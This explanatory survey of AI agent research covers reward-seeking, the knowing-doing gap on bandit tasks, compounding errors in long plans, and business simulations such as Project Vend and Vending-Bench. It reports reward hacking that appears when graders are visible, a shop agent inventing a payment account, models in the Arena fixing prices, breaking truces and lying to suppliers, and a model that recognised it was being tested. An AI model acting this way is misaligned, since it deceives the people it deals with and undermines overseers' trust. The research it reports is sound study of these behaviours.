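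Not every training run has this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. The toy models are consistent with this result if Olmo's training was less varied or if Olmo rarely thought about graders at first, but nobody has yet shown that either difference is the reason.

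### How far a learned motive carries

Reward-seeking may also appear only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model also cheated on other graded tasks. Yet it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, as the ordinary version did, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

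The CoinRun agent kept its habit in a setting where the habit no longer served the designers' purpose. Here, the cheating mostly appeared when the cues that had accompanied it in training were present, so a test that doesn't look like a graded task may miss it.

Good traits can spread too. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and that the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. Rewarding a trait directly makes it covary positively with reward, which caring did not do in the software example. However, a model that had only become better at recognising what graders want could also improve on many of these tests. Repeating the contrastive experiment before and after such training would help show whether the trait itself had strengthened.

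## Knowing the right action and taking another

An agent can have the right motive, work out the right move and then make a different one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. To measure it, they need a task with an undisputed right answer and a way to check what the model had worked out when it acted.

### Buttons and the upper-confidence-bound rule

The standard task is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent has a row of buttons, each of which gives random rewards around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. It has a limited number of presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each reward comes immediately after the press that produced it, so credit assignment is easy. The difficulty is choosing between the button with the best results so far and another that might be better.

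The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, makes this choice with a formula. At step *t* it gives each button *a* the score

mean reward of *a* + *α*√(log *t* / *N*(*a*))

and presses the button with the highest score. *N*(*a*) is the number of times the agent has pressed the button, and the constant *α* sets how much uncertainty counts.

Suppose after 20 presses, red has given an average reward of 0.6 over 16 presses and blue 0.4 over 4. With *α* = 1, red scores 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03 and blue scores 0.4 + 0.87 = 1.27. A greedy player presses red again because its average is higher. UCB presses blue, because four presses are too few to rule out that blue is the better button. An untried button has *N* = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

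### Greediness and frequency bias

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, on this task, using versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons and listed the earlier presses and the reward from each. The model could press a button 50 times.

With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 6.5 of them on average and the smallest tried 4. They tried nearly all of these in the first ten presses and then kept to the best one they had found. Doubling the game to 100 presses didn't make them try more. With 20 buttons, even the largest models left 55% untried. When the researchers told the models to answer without reasoning first, models of every size tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 70 billion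 parameters, levelled off in the same way.

The smallest Gemma model also had a cruder fault, which the researchers call frequency bias: it tended to choose whichever button had been pressed most often. To test for this, they took a short history of random presses, repeated the last one up to 100 times and recorded the model's next choice. In cases where another button had a better record, the smallest model still chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and was mostly greedy instead. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training models to imitate text, or simply from the models being weak.

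### Computing the rule and not following it

A greedy player may not know which action is better. To test this, the researchers had the largest model play 64 games of 50 presses each, asking it to write down the UCB rule, compute every button's score and act on the scores. They counted its reasoning as correct if the right button got the highest score, even when the arithmetic was slightly off. They reported that 87% of the rationales were correct, but after a correct rationale the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the best action only 21% of the time.

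The introduction to the same paper gives the greedy share as 64%, and both figures appear in the 2025 preprint and the published version. The paper's chart, which gives shares of all decisions, can reconcile them. A correct rationale came before a greedy action in 58.1% of decisions, before the best action in 21.6% and before some other action in 10.6%. These total 90.3%, slightly more than the 87% in the text. Among decisions with a correct rationale, the greedy share is therefore 58.1 / 90.3 = 64%, and the share of best actions is 24%.

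An action counted as greedy if the button pressed had the highest score among those already tried but not the highest overall. Only an untried button can outscore the best of the tried ones, so every greedy error in this study was a failure to press an untried button. A model that ignores one button for the last 40 presses of a game makes the same mistake 40 times, so the percentages are a poor measure of how many separate mistakes the model made.

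The paper prints in full one answer the model gave after pressing only the blue and green buttons, eleven times in total. The model gave blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47, though by its own formula both should have been about 1.6. It correctly wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores, but then named green as the highest and pressed it. It wrote that the untried buttons had priority, but that green's score was high enough to deserve another try.

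In this example the model's action follows its stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts its own numbers, so the error is in the reasoning that precedes the action. One example can't show how common this is, but the researchers got similar results with other prompts, including some that told the model always to prefer an infinite score.

### What made the choices better

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons. Training generally reduced regret, the reward that an agent loses by not always pressing the best button. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. At 10,000 updates the share had been lower than before training, perhaps because training first strengthened the greedy presses that were already earning rewards. Training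 also weakened frequency bias. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the share of presses that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but with many repetitions it stayed high.

Giving the model an extra reward of 1 the first time it tried each button in a game raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, and regret fell further. An agent can collect this bonus only once per button, so it can't keep repeating the same actions to collect more, as the key-and-door agent did with its key.

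Allowing longer reasoning also helped. Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens per press brought the smallest model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model, while limits of 16 or 64 tokens gave poor results. A model trained without written reasoning barely matched an untrained model that reasoned.

According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap only in the largest model, which they didn't train. The smaller models had trouble computing the scores.

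The largest improvement came from making the model press every button once before it chose freely. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported in their preprint that the 27-billion-parameter model then almost matched UCB. The model could use the results of exploration well, so its main problem was that it did not choose to explore enough. This is also evidence against the idea that it lacked a motive, since a model indifferent to reward would have had no reason to favour the buttons that gave high rewards.

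The result is weaker evidence that the model can follow UCB. Under the study's definition, the model can no longer make a greedy error once it has tried every button, and a player who favours the best average may do nearly as well as UCB over so few presses. A separate experiment does show that the network is large enough to play well. The smallest model came close to UCB's regret after imitating 32,000 games played with UCB, whether or not the examples included the working.

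### Newer models on similar tests

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and some newer models do much better on simple bandits. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on bandits with three options that paid 75, 50 and 25. On their regret scale, always choosing the best option scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and random choice would score 0.5. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5" and the payouts didn't vary, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47.

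The earlier fault returned when the options had meaningful names. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. In a clothing-recommendation version, OLMo's regret was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time. Gemini's regret was lower with these names, between 0.17 and 0.27, but reached 0.56 when the clothing options had misleading names that drew on general knowledge. Negative payouts made the models explore much more than equivalent positive ones. The researchers suggest that the models judge rewards against a scale learned from their training text.

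A test with three noiseless options is easy because pressing each one once reveals everything. *Failing to Explore* (2026) used harder interactive tasks. Simple programs that explore first and then exploit beat the models on every task and at every budget. In one task, the models had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape by querying locations. They often settled on a local peak early and used most of their remaining queries around it.

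Other studies test for this gap in more practical decisions. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, without letting them act, and then gave them the task with the tools available. On tasks that needed tools, the standard version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 out of 100 for naming the right ones and 57.3 for using them. The version that reasons at length scored 97.7 for naming them and 97.2 for using them.

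Reasoning seems to have closed the gap, but the reasoning version may just call tools more readily, whether or not it needs them. In tasks that needed no tools, it refrained from using them only 19% of the time, compared with 45% for the standard version. GPT-5 had a clearer gap on these tasks. It recognised that it needed no tool in 94% of them, but refrained from using one in only 59%.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested more recent models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, showed up only as noisy signs, and every week the model had to explain what it thought was happening before it placed an order. A score of 0 means a model did as well as a fixed ordering rule that ignores the signs. A score of 1 means it did as well as a program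 that reads the same signs, updates the probability of each problem and simulates about 200 possible futures before ordering.

All four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically in the week they began. Their scores were nevertheless far apart:

| Model | Share of hidden problems named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
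| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

Models ordered too little in some runs and too much in others. In one run, Claude correctly identified a blocked port but ordered nothing, even though its shelves had been empty for two weeks. It was counting on 104 units already on their way, which were stuck behind the same port. In another, DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit. GPT-5.4 often identified a spike in freight prices but did not act on it. In 87% of the runs with such a spike, it never used its option to lock in a rate.

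Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at acting rather than perceiving. This is fair up to a point, but a model can name a problem without knowing what to order. The reference program also had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. Part of their shortfall may therefore come from not knowing how long a port stays blocked, whereas Gemma had computed which button to press.

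### A language model at the locked door

The most detailed measurements come from a larger version of the key-and-door task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt it on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned and moved one cell. The 200 attempts included 3,194 decisions.

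The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers. The probes learned to predict the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from the moves the model chose, how much it valued each position.

With both estimates, they could split the expected regret of a move into two parts. The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. The rest is the value of perfect information, which is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it knew exactly where it was.

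Suppose the probes indicate a 0.6 probability that the agent is at position A and a 0.4 probability that it is at B. Moving up is worth 10 from A and 2 from B, and moving right is worth 6 from either. Moving up has the higher expected value, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. An agent that moves right gets 6, so its belief-action gap is 6.8 − 6 = 0.8. If it knew its position, it would move up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.4 − 6.8 = 1.6, and the total regret of moving right is 8.4 − 6 = 2.4.

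The researchers compared moves the model made immediately with moves it made after reasoning. Reasoning made the model's actions fit its beliefs better, reducing the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268. But the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. As far as the probes could tell, the beliefs had become less precise. On positions the probe hadn't trained on, its best guess was within one cell of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

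The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning. The first estimate predicted 29% of moves in new positions, barely better than guessing among four directions, and the second predicted 45%. A model's choices will look inconsistent with its values if those values are poorly estimated, so some of the improvement may come from the better estimate.

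The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to answer, to see when its choice of move settled. Its preferred move changed six times on average and then settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained a clear decision, the preferred move had almost always settled before it, typically by about 520 tokens.

Corrected beliefs about its surroundings explained few of the model's changes of preferred move. The researchers also asked the model six questions about its surroundings at these points, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong only 14 times. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers were still right.

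In the three most striking cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked about the same grid, correctly reported that the way was blocked. However, it gave these reports in a separate run, and the question may have prompted it to check a cell it hadn't checked when it moved.

### Three explanations

A model that makes the wrong choice may lack the ability to work out the right one. It may have the ability but not use it, like someone who can add up a restaurant bill but pays without checking it. Or it may work out the right choice but choose its action in some other way. Only the last is a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense, but all three can produce the same greedy press.

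A missing ability probably explains some of what small models do, since the smaller Gemma models had trouble even computing the scores. Other cases are harder to classify. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, built on small models, that search scientific papers for answers. Such an agent may correctly work out that the answer is probably in another section and then repeat the same search. The researchers blame the knowing-doing gap, and training the agents to draft a plan before acting made them more efficient without reducing their accuracy. That improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because drafting a plan could help an agent find an answer it lacked or act on one it already had.

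The bandits with misleading names are the best evidence that a model can have an ability and not use it. Qwen3-32B explored about as well as UCB when the names were meaningless, so it was able to explore. Only the names changed, so something about the word "Highest" kept it from exploring. Gemma's benefit from written reasoning is further evidence, although reasoning may also create an answer that the model didn't have before.

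It is harder to show that an agent has knowledge but doesn't use it to choose an action. Gemma's correct scores come closest, because the model wrote them down just before it acted, but its answer could equally have come from a failure to compare the numbers. Probes can't settle the question by themselves, because they may find information in a network's activations that the network never uses to choose an action.

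A better test is to change the information and see whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues changed both the text of the model's reasoning and its activations. When they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, its preference switched in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of the move it eventually made, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

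Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at a point in the network where the activations predicted fairly well how decided the model was. Shifting them towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random shift of the same size. Replacing them with activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time. The researchers point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may use it in another layer or in a form that the edits didn't reach.

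## Carrying out long plans

An agent that makes the right move almost every time can still fail at a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, the key-and-door agent completes its eight moves 92% of the time, but it would complete an 800-move route only about once in 3,100 attempts, even if it were aiming just as strongly to get through the door.

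### How errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps *H* after which the chance of success has fallen to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Success rate per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 90% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

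Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the plans it can complete ten times longer. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues argue that slow progress on short tests can therefore hide fast progress on long tasks. But the table also shows that an agent with even odds of completing 693 steps is 99% reliable over only ten, which is less encouraging for anyone who has to rely on it.

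The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that a mistake doesn't affect later steps, and that the agent never corrects its mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and undoes nine in ten of its errors with no further loss, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. It then has an even chance of completing 693 steps without lasting damage, compared with 69 if it corrected nothing.

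### Execution with the plan supplied

An agent may fail at a long task because it planned badly, lacked some knowledge, or made mistakes while carrying out a good plan. To isolate mistakes in execution, Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

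All the models except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters, got the first turn right nearly every time. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Larger models got through more turns, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

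Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, probably because longer text is harder to process or because a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To test these explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained no errors, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers inserted more wrong totals, an effect they call self-conditioning. One plausible cause is that a language model first learns to continue text in the way it has been going, and after a string of mistakes the most likely continuation is another mistake.

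Self-conditioning can't explain why the unbroken runs were so short, because each run ends at the first mistake, before there are any to imitate. It matters in tasks that can continue after a mistake, where one bad decision can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop.

Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. The Qwen3 thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have treated each turn as a new task, since the set-up removed their earlier reasoning and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, which gives the second explanation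 some support. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. In another test, the researchers measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in one turn correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5 was right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini on 99.81%, a difference that a short test would hardly detect.

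These models failed even though they had been told exactly what to do and how. They all date from 2025, and an agent that can write code would do the sum with a program, but an agent can't hand every judgement in a long project to a program.

### When errors are not independent

Suppose an agent makes a total of 100 errors across 100 runs of 100 steps each. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs will be error-free. If they come in bursts of ten, as self-conditioning might produce, about 90 runs will be error-free. If the agent goes wrong at the same step every time, every run will contain an error. The average success rate per step is 99% in each case, so it is a poor guide to whether a long plan will succeed unless one also knows how the errors are distributed.

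Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found errors concentrated on particular steps. They used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of *n* pieces on a one-dimensional board by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13. They told the models the best strategy and then asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. Earlier mistakes could no longer influence later answers, and this generally worked better than one long answer. However, the model also could not notice earlier mistakes, so one bad move lost the run.

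The models were almost never wrong on most moves, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once the puzzle had 12 or more pieces a side. GPT-5.2 was wrong that often on a few moves at 15 pieces a side. Different models mostly failed on different moves, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the model than from the puzzle.

The usual remedy for unreliable steps is to ask the model several times and take a majority vote. If the model gets a move right 90% of the time, a majority vote of nine answers is right 99.9% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the same vote is right just 27% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more reliable on easy moves but less reliable on hard ones. In the experiment, a form of voting raised o4-mini's success rate with 11 pieces a side from 14% to 76%, but with 12 pieces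 the success rate reached only 16%.

Pushkin and Abbé did better by letting the model look ahead. If repeated predictions of a move agree, their method accepts the move. If they disagree, the model plays out eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the method takes a vote over those sequences. A wrong move may produce a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Using this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in every run with 11 pieces a side and in 76% of runs with 13. The method can't catch a mistake if all the initial predictions agree on it.

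When GPT-5.2 got the first move in one of these sequences right, it tended to get the later moves right too. Multiplying the average success rates for each move would therefore underestimate how often such a model completes the whole sequence.

### Longer tasks on websites and computers

Puzzles leave out most of what makes real work difficult. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for testing how agents cope as more realistic tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an easy task doesn't count as long just because an agent takes 50 clumsy actions on it. For example, a perfect agent would need eight actions to find and buy wireless headphones for under $200.

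The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together. They collected over 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success rates stayed fairly steady while the extensions were small and then dropped sharply. The drop came early on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks.

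A constant error rate would instead give a curve that falls fastest at the beginning and then flattens out. The sharp drop suggests that agents become less reliable per step as tasks get longer. The tasks may also have become harder in other ways, because an agent doing several jobs at once has to keep them from interfering with each other.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, and on a sample of 40 its labels agreed closely with a human expert's. Planning errors, lost information and forgotten constraints were prominent. In one example of a forgotten constraint, the user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in its context. Someone who saw only the clean-up might conclude that the agent wasn't trying to follow the instruction.

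*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports a similar result for web agents. The agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history of other interactions. The information was often still available to them, but they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because their main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. It does show that an agent's plan and memory can fail before its individual actions do.

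### Measuring length in human time

A web purchase and a software repair are hard to compare by number of steps. The research organisation METR instead times human experts on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the agent's time horizon. It is a property of the agent, unlike the horizon of a task.

According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR's 2025 study found that leading models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a skilled person under about four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take over about four hours. A constant chance of failure per minute of task length would give roughly this pattern. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a four-hour task, it should have a 50% chance of completing a 72-minute task and a 96% chance of completing a four-minute task.

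METR also found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it grows eightfold in 21 months, so horizons measured in early 2025 are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. If the error rate is constant, an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

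*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the trend as measured but contested. Researchers disagree about whether tasks remain comparable across generations of models and whether the results carry over to messier work. The paper also stresses that a model's success depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and restarts it after errors. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, so a measured horizon reflects both the model and its harness.

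### Claude runs a shop

Running a business is a good test of long plans because the aim is explicit and progress is easy to measure. In early 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They prompted the model to make a profit and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, as Willison notes in *Project Vend*.

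Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop failed. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold some at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would stop offering discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Claudius made a sensible decision and didn't stick to it, whereas a single bad price could be explained by a gap between knowing what to do and doing it.

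A later trial in the Wall Street Journal newsroom went no better. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how, in December 2025, one Claude agent ran a kiosk there while another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000. The first agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined.

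It is hard to tell how strongly Claudius aimed at profit. Anthropic had trained the model to be helpful to the people it talked to, and a discount helps the customer who asks for one. The discounts could therefore have been a poor attempt to make a profit or a fairly successful attempt to win customers' approval. The made-up account is easier to interpret because it served neither aim.

### A simulated year of vending

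Andon Labs also built a simulation of such a business, *Vending-Bench 2*, which allows models to be compared under the same conditions. Each model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. According to the prompt, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

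The model has to plan for problems in the simulation. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, try to swap one product for another or go out of business. Deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If every mistake ruined the business, an agent that got 99.9% of its messages right would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. Models reach the end of the year because most mistakes cost them some money but don't end the run. For example, according to Futurism, GPT-5.1 paid one supplier that turned out to have closed, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

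Average final balances have roughly doubled within a year:

| Model | When reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

The last figure comes from Andon Labs' leaderboard, as reported in a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The Grok models have improved even more steeply. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists $35 for Grok 4.3, less than it started with, and $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

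Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is a sign that they can keep a long plan going, but getting good prices is ordinary commercial skill. The rise in scores therefore reflects both, and nobody has yet separated their contributions.

The balance also depends on what a model believes about its situation. Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth, with $9,628, although it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* introduces as the most powerful in the world. According to 新智元, Fable recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it paid about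 40% more than it needed to. Andon Labs attributes the result partly to this caution, and also to weak bargaining and a poor memory.

### Price-fixing and broken truces

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each gets its own score. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. Futurism reports that it got the price of bottled water raised to $3 and praised its own "pricing coordination". It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that were running out of stock.

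Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, while one of the other two models broke two and the other broke one. It recognised that price-fixing might be illegal before moving towards it.

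Opus 5 made $11,182 when it ran alone, although TechRepublic attributes that score to the competitive version. In the Arena round of July 2026, it made about $7,000, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400 and Kimi K3 about $3,200, so Opus 5 did not win the round despite 11 broken truces. The day after that round, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This may well have been accurate for the tests it was based on, because few tests have a model deal with the same rivals for a year.

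Every model in the simulation had the same instruction to maximise the balance, but the models differed in how well they could act on it. To profit from a cartel, an agent has to track its rivals' prices, propose terms that they will accept, remember the agreement and notice when breaking it would be more profitable. Claudius couldn't keep to its own decision about discounts, so it couldn't have done any of this. Anyone who studied only Claudius would have worried about an agent that gave its stock away, because Claudius's weak execution hid what a more capable agent might do with the same kind of goal.

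The comparison with Claudius is loose, however. The office shop had no rival machines to fix prices with, and its customers were real people, whom the model might have treated differently. Its prompt asked for profit but didn't make the final balance the only measure of success. Comparisons between models in the simulation are better evidence, and their results are less uniform.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that joined fewer cartels and made less money than its predecessors. The testers found none of the earlier deception. This looks like a trade-off between profit and good conduct, and the next release seemed to fit that pattern, since Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a return towards the earlier behaviour.

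But GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of these models, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. The newer Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and refused every time. Competence makes profitable misconduct possible, but whether a model engages in it must depend on something else, such as the other things its training led it to care about.

Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers, and one case shows how much skill a useful lie can take. It was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule matters because models often misremember prices,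 and a less capable model might have given the same false figure by accident.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and run them in the real world rather than in a simulation, again for profit. In early December 2026 the page listed 15 businesses, including a service for printing funeral programmes at short notice. They had made 12 sales between them, and each was losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. An agent with no customers has little opportunity to overcharge them, so these businesses can't yet show how the same models would behave in a real market if they were good at running a business.

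## What models say they want and what they do

The simplest way to find out what a model cares about is to ask it. Researchers can treat its answer, a stated aim, as a measurement of its motive. A good measurement would change when the motive changed, but not when only the wording of the question did. Researchers test the measurement by comparing what models say with what they choose.

### Fifty-six values in twelve countries

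Psychologists speak of a value-action gap when, for example, people care about recycling but don't recycle. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for the same gap in language models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, into 132 scenarios, and took 56 values, including equality, loyalty and social power, from a standard psychological theory. For each value in each scenario, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

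Seven models then separately rated how far they agreed with a value in a given scenario and chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree", which left 7,392 pairs per model. The share of pairs in which the rating and the choice didn't match ranged from 14% for GPT-4o to 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The paper's main measure makes the gap look larger. It is an F1 score, which here equals

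2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

where *B* is the number of pairs in which both answers were "disagree" and *M* is the number of mismatches. Pairs in which both answers were "agree" don't count, although the models agreed with most values. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18, even though their mismatch rates were 15% and 19%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

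It is fairer to compare each model's mismatch rate with the rate expected if its two sets of answers were unrelated, which can be roughly estimated from the published figures. GPT-3.5-turbo said it disagreed with a value in about 21% of cases but chose the action that rejected the value in under 3%. Unrelated answers with those frequencies would mismatch about 22% of the time, hardly more than the 19% observed. For GPT-4o-mini, unrelated answers would mismatch about 29% of the time, nearly twice its actual rate. GPT-4o-mini's statements therefore helped predict its choices, while GPT-3.5-turbo's helped very little.

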